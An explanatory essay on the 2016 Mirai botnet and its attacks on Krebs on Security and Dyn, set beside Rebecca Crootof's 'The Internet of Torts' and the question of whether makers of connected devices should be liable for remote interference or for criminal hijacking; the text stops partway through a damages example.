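# The Mirai botnet, Rebecca Crootof's "The Internet of Torts" and product liability for connected devices and AI

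## The Mirai botnet and what Crootof's article covers

Mirai is malicious software that in 2016 took control of hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to knock websites offline. A group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together is called a botnet. The devices Mirai hijacked are part of the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of physical objects with sensors, software and a network connection, and also includes cars and pacemakers. They were easy to hijack because many still had their factory passwords, which raised the question of whether their makers should pay for the damage.

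The obvious place to look for an answer is product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm their defective products cause. Rebecca Crootof, then a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *The Internet of Torts* (Duke Law Journal, 2019) that companies selling connected devices should face wider civil liability. But she is concerned with the harm that follows when the company itself alters or switches off a device it has sold, which is a different danger from Mirai's.

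### How Mirai worked

Mirai spread by guessing passwords. An infected device probed more or less random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, Mirai tried ten combinations of username and password from a built-in list of 62, most of them factory settings. If a guess worked, Mirai sent the device's address to the attackers' server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while it waited for commands. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attackers chose a target and had the infected devices all send traffic to it until it could no longer serve its ordinary visitors.

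An infected camera kept working, perhaps a bit sluggishly, so its owner had little reason to notice. Restarting the camera removed the infection, but Mirai was usually back within minutes unless the owner also changed the password.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, traced the botnet's growth over seven months. They watched 4.7 million internet addresses for incoming probes and recognised Mirai's by a number its code put in each one, which other traffic would match by chance about once in four billion times. These probes came from 55 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because internet providers keep assigning home devices new addresses. So they counted the devices active at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 in September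 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The peak therefore came after the best-known attacks. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* puts it in September, but the hourly counts in the 2017 paper, which he co-authored, put it two months later. The botnet that attacked in September had at most about half as many devices as the headline figure.

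The researchers could identify the type or maker in only about a third of the responses they collected from infected devices. Within that third, cameras, recorders and routers dominated, and the makers with the most infections were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. About 40 percent of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets were in the United States. A victim might therefore be suing a manufacturer in one country over a camera in another.

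### The attacks of September and October 2016

On September 21, 2016, Mirai hit Krebs on Security, the website of the computer-security journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. The site had already drawn well over two hundred attacks since 2012, and this one was 35 times the average size. There is little doubt that it came from Mirai, because Antonakakis and colleagues found that 96 percent of the 12,847 attacking addresses they sampled had also been sending out Mirai's probes.

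A month later, on October 21, an attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The researchers report that the attack involved about 107,000 addresses but give no volume of traffic. The match with Mirai's probes was also weaker, at 71 percent, so other machines may have joined in.

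They doubt that Dyn was the real target. The Dyn addresses under attack handled lookups for Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking Xbox Live and other gaming services that day. If they are right, people lost access to Netflix and PayPal as a side effect of an attack on a gaming network. A lawyer would see that harm as only remotely connected to a badly secured camera.

Three young men, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in December 2017 to crimes connected with Mirai. They helped the government with other investigations and received probation and community service. In a separate case over attacks on Rutgers University, where Jha had been a student, a court ordered him to pay $8.6 million and serve six months of home confinement. These cases do not establish who attacked Dyn. Mirai's source code had been public since September 30, 2016, three weeks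 before that attack, and rival operators were running their own versions. The researchers trace the Krebs and Dyn attacks to separate sets of control servers.

### Larger botnets since

Many later botnets descend from Mirai's published code. The most powerful so far is Aisuru, which researchers first spotted in August 2024. By February 2026 it had produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the traffic that hit Krebs. Yet it does not seem to be much bigger than Mirai was at its height. Tarre (2026), in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*, reports that the network operator Arelion estimates Aisuru at more than 500,000 hijacked IoT devices and Android systems. The counts for the two botnets rest on different methods, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the increase in attack size comes from how much traffic each device can send.

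In late March 2026, police forces from several countries acted against Aisuru and another large botnet, Kimwolf. According to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), attacks did not ease for Russian targets. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, finds that law enforcement has had some effect on the number of attacks, but that attacks have grown more intense as attackers build "super-botnets" and add hijacked cloud servers.

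Even the fall in numbers is uncertain. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, counted 18.2 million attacks on network connections in the third quarter of 2026, up 38 percent, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Cloudflare also recorded more than 930 exceptionally large attacks in half a year, according to Antipov's *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is already the norm") (2026). The attack on Krebs, among the largest on record in 2016, was smaller than a terabit per second.

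### The law in outline

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In American law, which is Crootof's subject, the most general tort is negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant's product was defective and caused the harm.

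Product liability draws on both ideas, and courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in production, as when one camera leaves the factory with bad wiring. Courts tend to apply strict liability in these cases. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, and so in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, a court may ask whether the product was less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect, whether its risks outweigh its usefulness, or whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a hidden risk that an adequate warning would have reduced. Courts usually apply something closer to negligence in design and warning cases. If a factory password shared by a whole product line is a defect at all, it is most naturally a design defect.

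Crootof points out that a company cannot escape product liability by contract. People who never bought the product can also sue, and both features matter for connected devices.

Plaintiffs still have to show proximate cause, meaning that the harm was close enough to the defendant's conduct, and foreseeable enough, for the law to hold the defendant responsible. In every Mirai attack, a crime comes between the device maker's conduct and the victim's harm, and that crime may break the link between them. Lawyers call a later event or act that breaks the link an intervening cause.

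The other obstacle is the economic-loss rule, under which tort law usually does not compensate financial loss without injury or damage to other property. An online shop that lost a day's sales when Dyn went down is close to a textbook case. Crootof notes that this rule and the rules on who has enough at stake to sue bar many suits that IoT companies would otherwise lose. She does not pursue the point because she is concerned with physical harms.

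### What the article is about

Crootof uses the term "corporate remote interference" for a company's altering or deactivating a device remotely, either through a software update or by ending a service the device depends on. For example, car lenders fit leased vehicles with a switch that lets them stop the car from starting, sometimes days after a missed payment. There are reports of parents who could not drive a child to the emergency room and of cars that shut off while idling at an intersection. The Revolv, a hub for controlling household devices, became useless when the company behind it ended support. Crootof argues that contract and tort law together shield companies from paying for the injuries such acts can cause, and she proposes reforms to both.

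"The Internet of Torts" explicitly "brackets cybersecurity-related harms", and a later footnote also excludes privacy harms and purely economic harms. Mirai is therefore outside the article's scope, both because the attack was a cybersecurity matter and because most of the resulting loss was financial.

Crootof does discuss hacking, to show how much damage a connected object can do. Over about two pages she describes researchers who took control of a moving Jeep, a recall of more than 400,000 pacemakers over a security flaw, and the NotPetya malware, which forced hospitals to cancel operations. Mirai appears in note 137, to a sentence in which she concedes that hackable devices are a problem worth addressing. The note lists harms done by hacked devices, from strangers shouting at children through baby monitors to botnets that took down large parts of the internet, and cites a press report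 on the Dyn attack for the botnets. Her closing pages, on causation and on whether courts, legislatures or agencies should act, do not mention Mirai again.

The sentence with the note contrasts criminal hackers with companies. Crootof argues that attention to the hackers distracts from the companies, because "corporations can do anything hackers can do—but their actions are legitimized by contract."

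This is a good point about the person who owns the device. A car that will not start strands its driver whether a thief or a lender disabled it, and only the lender can produce a signed agreement. The point fits Mirai less well. The agreement binds the customer who accepted it, and no camera's terms of service could have given anyone permission to flood Dyn. The makers of the infected devices also could not necessarily do what the hackers did. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the devices had little infrastructure for applying security patches, so the criminals probably had better remote control of some of them than the manufacturers did.

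### Hijacking and remote interference side by side

| | Hijacking, as with Mirai | Corporate remote interference |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An outsider, without permission | The company that makes, sells or services the device |
| Whether the user agreed | No | Usually, at least on paper, by accepting the terms of service |
| Who is hurt | Mostly strangers: the target and those who rely on it | Mostly the user and the household, sometimes bystanders |
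| What kind of loss follows | Mostly financial: interrupted service, lost sales, the cost of defence | In the cases Crootof studies, bodily injury and property damage |

These differences put the injured parties in nearly opposite legal positions. The driver whose lender disabled the car can show a physical injury and knows which company acted, but has accepted terms that permit the act. Dyn and its customers accepted no terms from any camera maker, but their claims would face the intervening crime and the economic-loss rule. An argument that removes the driver's obstacles may therefore do little to help Dyn.

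The table describes only typical cases. Hijacking can injure the user, as the Jeep experiment showed. Remote interference can also lead to a crime by an outsider, for instance when a company disables a smart lock and a burglar walks in. Crootof covers this second situation, which is the part of her argument closest to Mirai.

Crootof's definition of remote interference also covers the security patches that companies send to devices they have already sold. In November 2016, a Mirai variant attacked the routers of Deutsche Telekom's customers through a flaw in the system for managing them remotely, and about 900,000 of them crashed. Deutsche Telekom was able to repair them quickly by sending out an automatic update. A liability rule that discouraged companies from interfering remotely with customers' devices would leave more devices open to attacks like Mirai. Crootof counts security fixes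 among the benefits of remote interference and wants the law to preserve them.

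## Why Crootof thinks the law protects device companies, and what she would change

A company that sells an internet-connected garage-door opener can monitor how the customer uses it and switch it off years later, while the seller of an ordinary one loses control of it at the sale. Crootof argues that companies will injure people by using this power, and that contract law, tort law and the market all fail to make companies pay for those injuries.

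### Enforcing a contract from a distance

Companies have long written contract terms that they could not enforce. Car rental firms, for example, forbade customers to leave the state but rarely found out when they did. Tracking devices made such terms enforceable. One renter expected a bill of $259.51 but had to pay $3,405.05 because the company charged a dollar a mile for crossing state lines. Another woman's car loan confined her to four counties. When she drove outside them to reach a shelter and escape an abusive husband, the lender sent a tow truck for the car.

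Companies can also enforce their wishes remotely. In April 2017 a man who was having trouble with his new Garadget, an internet-connected garage-door opener, left an angry comment on the company's forum and a one-star review on Amazon. Denis Grisak, who invented and distributed the product, responded by blocking the unit from connecting to its server. The buyer had not yet activated the opener, so he was in no danger. Crootof points out that another customer might have been locked out, or left with an open garage.

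Traditional repossession is slow and expensive, which gives debtors some protection. An agent repossessing a car may not commit a "breach of the peace", and courts in Connecticut and New York have held that the owner's spoken protest alone can make the repossession unlawful. Lenders therefore often called first and negotiated. Disabling a car remotely costs almost nothing, and the owner has no agent to protest to. One driver said his lender routinely shut down his car although he was up to date with his payments. He once had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home.

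Lenders reply that repossession is worse. Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) argues that disabling a car avoids the violence that can break out when someone comes to take it, and reports creditors' claims that the devices let them finance more buyers. Crootof concedes that remote interference can make products cheaper and credit easier to get, and that it spares repossession agents and bystanders some danger. Atta-Krah (2016) is less sure that the credit is a benefit, and warns that loans tied to these devices can harm borrowers, the lending industry and the wider economy.

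If easier credit is a benefit, that is a reason to let lenders disable cars, but it doesn't settle who should pay when a lender does so dangerously. In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, a July 2018 blog post, Crootof adds that the injuries will fall mostly on the poor, the same people easier credit is supposed to help.

### How strong is the evidence of injury?

Companies have remotely deleted e-books and blocked music files for years without physically hurting anyone. Crootof argues that cars, ovens and pacemakers are different because remote interference can injure someone directly, as when a company deactivates an implant. Interference can also silence an alarm that someone relies on or expose them to another danger, such as a burglar.

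There is little evidence that companies have injured people this way. Some of her examples are malfunctions rather than a company's decision to change a device. In 2016 a man sued Dexcom, the maker of a connected glucose monitor, after he passed out from low blood sugar and crashed his car. He alleged that the alarm had failed to sound. The deliberate acts she documents, such as the one against the Garadget buyer, mostly caused annoyance and expense.

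Even the story of the car that stopped in traffic is disputed. Auto Dealer Today complains that one consumer made the allegation, *The New York Times* reported it, and other publications repeated it until it was accepted as fact. Crootof's source is the *Times* article. Her argument can still hold if the story is wrong, because she claims only that such injuries are foreseeable and will become more common as connected devices spread. But the dispute leaves it uncertain how large the problem is now.

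### What customers sign away

The contract is the first obstacle an injured customer faces. Many terms of service contain an exculpatory clause, which limits or disclaims the company's liability. Nest, Google's smart-home brand, capped its liability at twice what the customer had paid. Tesla's warranty purported to exclude even claims for gross negligence.

Louisiana, Montana and Virginia reject clauses that limit liability for future physical injury, and most states do not let a clause protect a company that caused harm intentionally or through gross negligence. Outside those three states, a well-drafted clause can still cover ordinary carelessness. Grisak acted in retaliation, so a clause would probably not have protected him. If a system had automatically disabled the same door after a missed payment, the clause might still have protected the company.

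A court can also strike out a term as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but it rarely does so in consumer cases. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on which states base their sales rules, presumes that a limit on liability for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but it has no such presumption for property damage.

Warranty claims fail for other reasons. Most sales carry an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, but the promise doesn't cover services. A connected device combines goods and services, so a court asks which part predominates. An Amazon Echo, which does little without Amazon's servers, might count as mainly a service. A smart scale would count as goods, but the promise covers only its condition at the time of sale, and the seller can limit or disclaim the promise.

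Tort law also covers taking or tampering with someone else's property, but only if the owner did not consent, and the terms of service normally say that the company may alter or deactivate the device.

These obstacles are weakest for the injuries that concern Crootof most. The presumption in the Uniform Commercial Code favours people with bodily injuries, and a company cannot contract out of product liability at all. Crootof answers partly that, in practice, injured people may believe that a void clause binds them, or find that they have agreed to arbitration and cannot join a class action.

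An August 2018 post on the technology blog DSHR, responding to Crootof's blog posts, describes further practical obstacles. To prove a defect, customers must examine software that the law may forbid them to inspect, and many manufacturers are tiny companies in Shenzhen with almost no profit from which to pay damages. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, goes too far in concluding that licence terms shield large companies from product liability. The point about small manufacturers is harder to answer, because wider liability achieves little against a company that cannot pay.

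### A car disabled in an intersection

Crootof's example of a car disabled while idling in an intersection shows how these rules combine. Suppose a driver misses a lease payment and the lender remotely disables the car. Another car then runs into it and injures the driver.

Warranty law is little help because the car was in good order when the lease began. The driver agreed to the device, so the lender did not tamper with the car without consent. Battery and false imprisonment require intent to touch or confine someone, which the lender lacked. Even the presumption against limiting liability for bodily injury may not apply easily, because the disabled car caused the injury only indirectly.

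Product liability looks more promising, but the device did what its maker built it to do, so it has no manufacturing defect. The lease disclosed that the lender could disable the car, so a claim of inadequate warning will probably fail too. That leaves a design defect, which the driver would have to prove under one of the three tests:

- **Consumer expectations.** A jury might well find that reasonable people do not expect a car to die in traffic. But the notice in the lease counts against the driver, and the surprise will fade as remote shutdowns become familiar.
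- **Risk against usefulness.** A connected car is both very useful and very dangerous, and Crootof thinks courts decide such cases arbitrarily.
- **Reasonable alternative design.** The driver could propose a device that cannot disable a car idling at an intersection. The maker could reply that this would cost too much, require new software to monitor the car's speed, or amount to a different product.

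Crootof thinks a court could find precedent for either side, but the maker's case may be weaker than she suggests. The National Consumer Law Center, in its principles for laws on electronic repossession, would allow devices that prevent a car from starting but not devices that shut off a running car. *Auto Dealer Today* doubts that starter-interrupt devices stop running cars. If they don't, the safer design is already on the market, and a maker whose device did stop a running car would struggle to argue that the safer design was infeasible.

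She objects more broadly that all these tests judge a design as it stood at the time of sale, while a company can keep changing a connected product. Peck (2022) similarly observes that such a product never really leaves its maker's hands. The objection is strong when a later update creates the danger, for instance by disabling a fire alarm. It is weaker for the car, because the ability to disable it was part of the original design, which a court can judge in the usual way.

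The driver also has to decide whom to sue, because the lender sent the signal but did not make the device. Crootof uses "IoT companies" to mean manufacturers, distributors and service providers, and accepts that a court would have to distinguish between them.

### Repossession agent, utility or landlord?

A negligence claim would depend on what duty of care the lender owed the driver. Crootof expects courts to compare the lender with a familiar business, and which business they choose could decide the case.

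A repossession agent owes a debtor very little beyond keeping the peace, so the driver probably loses on that comparison. A utility company must give reasonable notice before cutting off service, and courts expect it to consider what damage the cutoff could do. Under the utility comparison, a driver who had no warning would have a much better case. But a utility generally owes this duty only to its own customers, so an injured passenger might have no claim.

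A landlord must protect tenants from foreseeable dangers, including crime, in the areas the landlord controls. The comparison to landlords is the most generous one for customers who pay on time. But once a tenant stops paying, the landlord can evict them, in most places even in freezing weather. The driver in the intersection has missed a payment, so the comparison might give the driver only a right to notice.

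Courts may not need any of these comparisons. American tort law already requires people to use reasonable care, ordinarily, when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and stopping a car in traffic plainly creates such a risk. Crootof concedes that the duty she wants may be a specific version of this general one. She still thinks it is worth spelling out, because a judge who compares the company to a repossession agent could miss it.

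### Why buyers do not solve the problem

Crootof doubts that customers can tell which devices are safer, so they may be unable to avoid ones that could strand them. She cites research on software licences in which only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the terms for even a second. When buyers cannot recognise safety, a careful company cannot charge extra for it and has little reason to provide it. Economists call this a market for lemons. Switching is also difficult for a household whose devices all depend on one company's system.

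Reputation restrains companies in some cases. Crootof notes that the speaker company Sonos lost customers after it said it would withhold updates from people who rejected its new privacy policy. She also thinks no company would deactivate a pacemaker over a missed payment. But in these cases everyone can see who is responsible. After a collision in an intersection, people are likely to blame the other driver. A borrower with poor credit may also be unable to get a loan from a lender that does not use the device.

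Crootof argues that the company should be liable under any of the main theories of tort law. Under the economic theory associated with Guido Calabresi, for example, liability should fall on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and act on the result. The driver could have avoided the shutdown by paying, but only the lender could choose when it happened.

### What history can and cannot show

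Crootof uses the history of tort law to show that courts have changed the rules before. In preindustrial America, injury claims were rare, and courts applied something close to strict liability. Then railways, factories and steamboats began injuring large numbers of strangers. Between about 1820 and 1870, courts began to require proof of negligence instead, which made industry harder to sue. Some historians think judges wanted to protect young industries, while others emphasise the new accidents between strangers or the politics of the time.

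Mass production led courts to expand manufacturers' liability. Under the old rule, only someone who had a contract with the seller could sue over a dangerous product. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to people beyond the immediate buyer if its product would endanger life when carelessly made. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor argued for strict liability because mass production had ended the close relationship between producer and consumer, and the public could no longer inspect how companies made things. His view prevailed in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defect.

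This history shows that courts can expand liability when technology changes, but not that they should do so now. Traynor argued for expanding it because manufacturers had become distant from their customers, whereas Crootof does so because connected devices have brought them close again. She can reasonably say that customers depend on the company in both situations, but that is an argument about power that isn't found in the precedents.

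The history can also be read in more than one way. In her second blog post, *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, Crootof describes the rise of negligence as partly an expansion of liability, because people now owed a duty to strangers as well, but in the article she treats it as a contraction. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* suggests another pattern, in which courts apply strict liability while a technology is new and relax it once they know how much safety to expect.

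### The changes she proposes

Crootof offers several reforms without insisting on any one of them. She would have courts adopt a strong presumption that a clause is unconscionable if it waives liability for foreseeable physical harm from remote interference. Failing that, she would have them read such clauses narrowly. The usual defence, that these clauses keep prices down, has some force for a gym membership but less for a device whose owner has no idea when the company might disable it.

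Crootof's central proposal is a duty to interfere only when it is reasonably safe to do so. Companies would owe this duty to bystanders as well as users, and the duty would grow stricter as harm became more foreseeable or more serious. The standard would also depend on the company's reason for interfering. It would be higher, possibly even a presumption of strict liability, if the company had changed its policy for its own benefit, and lower if it was genuinely following new regulations or acting in the interest of users or the public.

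Crootof proposes the lower standard to protect useful updates. Tesla once shortened the Model 3's braking distance by nineteen feet with a software update, and a rule that discouraged such changes could lead to deaths. But courts may struggle to tell good updates from bad ones. In one case she cites, a safety update stopped some Jeeps from shifting into neutral on their own but also disabled some of their four-wheel-drive functions. A lower standard would help the manufacturer in such a case, but the manufacturer would still have to defend the update in court.

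She also suggests an implied warranty of reasonable interference, a promise that the law would read into every sale of a connected device. It would apply whether the device was mainly a good or a service, and would protect bystanders. She expects it to help only temporarily, because companies would write weaker express warranties and courts often let those prevail.

Within product liability, she proposes a fourth kind of defect, the interference defect, for devices that remote interference makes dangerous. She also favours stronger warnings, which are the most modest of her ideas and perhaps the most useful for leased cars. Connecticut already requires a lender to get separate agreement to electronic repossession and to give at least fifteen days' notice, stating the alleged breach and whom to contact. Such notice would have given the driver in the intersection time to pay, dispute the debt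 or leave the car at home.

She would go further for devices on which people's safety depends, such as pacemakers, fire alarms and cars, and treat the companies as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, holds a position of trust and therefore owes a duty of loyalty. Courts could award punitive damages for breaching that duty, as Grisak's treatment of the Garadget buyer clearly would have. The DSHR blogger finds this approach more promising than new product-liability rules, mainly because courts could develop much of it without legislation that companies would lobby against.

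But a duty of loyalty suits a lender poorly, because a lender and a borrower in default have opposing interests. The blog version of the proposal would even forbid companies to use a device's data to detect breaches of contract. A duty to act safely would address the danger without requiring the lender to take the borrower's side.

### Courts, legislatures and agencies

Crootof wants all three to act. Courts can fit liability to the device and the injury, and they can start before anyone passes a law. But they can decide only the cases that reach them, and arbitration clauses, legal costs and confidential settlements keep many out of court. Some customers will not even know that a company altered their device.

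Legislatures are better than courts at dealing with small harms spread over many people, and at weighing safety against other goals. Agencies can build expertise, demand information from companies and act regardless of the fine print that customers accepted. But they are more vulnerable than judges to pressure from the industries they regulate.

Commercial law could also address remote disabling. In *Automating Repossession*, Moringiello (2022) recommends how the Uniform Commercial Code should treat it as a creditor's remedy. Such rules could specify in advance when a lender may disable a car, whereas a tort suit comes after someone has been hurt.

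States already treat starter-interrupt devices differently. According to CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine*, California lets dealers who lend to their own customers use them, while a Wisconsin regulator concluded in 2012 that they were illegal. Crootof sees value in state experiments because one state's rule can show the rest of the country what is feasible. She imagines a California rule that would let lenders disable a car only when it is parked within five miles of where it spends 60 percent of its time.

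That rule would keep cars from stopping in intersections, but the lender would need to know where each borrower's car usually is. Crootof acknowledges the general problem that greater liability gives companies more reason to watch their customers.

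## Whether a maker should pay when criminals hijack its devices

Crootof writes about companies, but she acknowledges in note 357 that her definition of an interference defect would also cover harm by criminal hackers. A device has this defect when remote interference makes it inherently dangerous by directly harming someone, deactivating a critical service that someone relies on, or foreseeably enabling another source of harm. Crootof adds that courts could use a narrower definition limited to companies, but she does not choose between the two.

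The wider definition covers a camera taken over by a criminal even if the maker had secured it well, a problem Crootof does not discuss. A lender that disables a car interferes with it directly, but the maker of a hacked camera has done nothing at that moment. Crootof leaves open whether courts should apply strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, a maker that had taken every sensible precaution would still pay for an ingenious hack. Under negligence, the victim would have to show that the security was careless, which is close to what a design-defect claim already requires. The new defect would mainly allow a court to judge the device as it was when the criminal took it over, as well as when it was sold.

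### The direct case for liability

Other writers had already argued that companies should pay when poor security lets criminals in, and Crootof cites several of them in a note. In 2005 Michael Rustad, a law professor, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist, proposed a tort of "negligent enablement of cybercrime". They doubted that courts would stretch product liability to cover software. In a separate article, they apply the theory to stolen personal data, arguing that victims should be able to sue a company that held their data and failed to take reasonable security measures.

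In *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, Butler (2017) argues for holding device makers specifically liable, using the attacks on Krebs and Dyn as his main examples. He thinks product liability suits connected devices better than earlier software, because insecure devices endanger bystanders and their makers can often repair them remotely. In *An Exploration of Strict Products Liability and the Internet of Things*, Dean (2018) expects strict liability to apply to these devices because their failures will injure people and damage property.

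By Dean's reasoning, a maker is most likely to have to pay when a hijacking causes bodily injury, such as when a criminal disables a connected car's brakes and the driver is hurt. Courts already hear claims over software that hurts people. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites cases about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection.

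Mirai's victims are in a weaker position. Suppose an online shop lost a day's sales when Dyn went down, and it then sues a company whose cameras were used in the attack.

### The factory password as a design defect

The shop has a good chance of convincing a court that the maker's failure to change the default passwords was a design defect because, as Butler points out, changing them is neither difficult nor costly. The maker could have given each camera its own password, or designed the camera to stay offline until the owner chose a new one. Either design would leave the camera just as useful.

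That argument works best when courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness or look at alternative designs. The consumer-expectations test fits badly, because few buyers have any expectations about a camera's software, and an infected camera keeps filming.

Software makers usually reply that all software contains undiscovered flaws, so a flaw alone does not prove carelessness. Musser generally accepts this and opposes most proposals for liability based on security flaws. But he considers a built-in password of "admin" an obvious vulnerability, and notes that most such flaws are trivial to identify.

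The maker's better defence is the date of sale, because a camera sold in 2010 might have met the standards of its time. That would have been hard to argue for a camera sold in 2016. Butler cites warnings about insecure devices from the security company Symantec in 2014 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2015, and a July 2016 press report that 25,000 hacked surveillance cameras had attacked a jewellery shop's website.

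For older devices, Butler proposes that makers have a duty to patch serious flaws after sale if a reasonable company in their position would do so. More than half the states already recognise a duty to warn customers about dangers discovered later, but a warning does little to stop a botnet because the owner may not know or care that their camera is attacking someone else.

He concedes that makers of cheap electronics may not have enough contact with their customers to do this. This gap is serious because many of the devices Mirai infected had little infrastructure for receiving patches. If the duty depends on being able to reach the device, a company can avoid the duty by selling cameras that nobody can update. A court could close the gap by treating the lack of any update system as a design defect in its own right.

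### Whether the crime breaks the chain

The shop must also show that the hackers' crime did not break the legal link between the camera maker and the shop's loss. Crootof discusses cases on both sides. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a woman's car failed in a remote area, where a man found, raped and murdered her. Nebraska's highest court dismissed her parents' suit because Ford had no reason to expect such a crime. In *Addis v. Steele* (1995), a Massachusetts court held an inn liable for injuries in a fire that an arsonist set. The inn had no adequate escape route, so injury in a fire was foreseeable whoever started it.

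Mirai is closer to the inn than to the car. A car has to be reliable for many reasons, and protecting people from murderers is a remote one. But a password exists to keep outsiders out, so the risk of a break-in is what makes a bad password dangerous.

Crootof also relies on *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), in which a landlord had to take reasonable steps to protect tenants from assault. Musser reads the case narrowly, because the court tied the duty to what the landlord knew. The landlord knew of a series of assaults in the building's common areas but had stopped employing a doorman. On this reading, a camera maker would owe a similar duty only if it had known about a particular kind of attack, not just that hackers exist. The warnings Butler collects might be enough to show such knowledge for cameras sold in 2016.

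The low cost of the precaution also helps the shop. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1999), a Louisiana case about crime against customers, the court held that crime must be very foreseeable before a business has to post security guards, but less so for smaller measures. Changing how a camera handles passwords is a very small measure, so it would require less foreseeability than posting guards.

Courts have been more reluctant in product-liability cases. Musser cites failed claims over hollow-point bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned. The camera maker could argue that Mirai's operators altered its product just as the bombers altered the fertiliser. The shop could answer that the bullets and fertiliser worked as intended, whereas a camera is not supposed to accept commands from strangers.

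Crootof argues that courts should apply an expansive standard of causation when a company's remote interference lets a third party cause harm, because the company is best placed to prevent the injury and the person who inflicts it may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Both reasons apply to botnets. But she bases the proposal on the company's continuing relationship with its users, and the shop was not one of the camera maker's users.

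### What a company owes to strangers

Robert Rabin, the torts scholar who coined the term "enabling torts", argues that someone who enables another person's wrong can be liable even without any relationship to the victim. His examples include drivers who leave their keys in the ignition, allowing a thief to take the car and injure someone. A maker that sells cameras with factory passwords is somewhat like these drivers, because it makes the cameras easier for criminals to hijack.

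The tort theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think Rabin overstates what his cases show. They think courts impose liability in these cases because a special relationship gave the defendant a duty to protect someone. They collect evidence that courts still resist a general rule against enabling wrongdoing. For example, a car manufacturer need not tell its dealers to turn away incompetent drivers, even though some of those drivers will certainly buy its cars.

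Even the ignition cases reach different results. *More Is Different* (Heverly 2020) cites a California court's survey of them. In those cases, courts held defendants responsible only in special circumstances, such as leaving a 26-ton bulldozer unlocked and unattended. They found no such circumstances where a farm camp operator always left keys in its trucks. One camera is much less dangerous than a truck, but a company that ships a million cameras with the same password creates a danger closer to that of the bulldozer.

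Rabin's view favors the shop, and a court could adopt it fairly easily if the botnet had physically injured someone. But the general duty of care covers physical harm and not financial loss. Musser therefore finds it odd to make software companies pay for losses that hackers cause when the companies would owe nothing if they caused the same losses themselves. If the camera maker had knocked Dyn offline with a botched update, the shop would probably have had no claim for its lost sales, and it is hard to see why the maker should owe more because a criminal caused the outage.

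### The shop lost only money

The shop's case probably fails under the economic-loss rule. Butler tries to avoid the rule by arguing that denial-of-service attacks also damage property. He cites a survey by Incapsula, a company that sold protection against such attacks, in which more than half of the businesses had to replace hardware or software and a third had lost customer data. But the draft restatement he relies on defines property damage as damage to tangible property, which does not obviously include data. A flood of traffic also does not steal data, so some of these losses must come from other intrusions. Butler accepts that lost productivity and customer trust would not count without property damage.

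His other argument is that bystanders never had a chance to protect themselves by contract. This answers one justification for the rule, that buyers and sellers should settle financial risks between themselves. Musser explains that when the parties are strangers, courts justify the rule differently. They worry that financial losses spread so far that a moment's carelessness could bankrupt even a rich company. The Dyn attack illustrates this worry, because an unknown number of businesses depended on the websites it took down.

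The rule varies by state. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court found that the rule did not clearly bar the claims in six of the eleven states considered. The shop's best precedent is from New Jersey, whose highest court let an airline sue for business lost when a chemical leak forced it to evacuate its terminal (*People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail*, 1985). But the airline, unlike the customers of Dyn's customers, belonged to a small, identifiable group next to the leak.

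Musser would relax the rule only for people with a contract, or something close to one, with the software's developer. He compares developers to professionals such as lawyers, who can be liable to clients for financial loss. This would help some buyers of insecure products, but not the shop, Dyn or Krebs, whose site went offline for several days after its security provider ended its free protection.

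### Dividing the loss among thousands of devices

Suppose the shop overcomes all these obstacles. As an invented example, say it lost $10 million in sales and the attack used 100,000 devices. If each device did an equal share of the damage, that is $100 per device.

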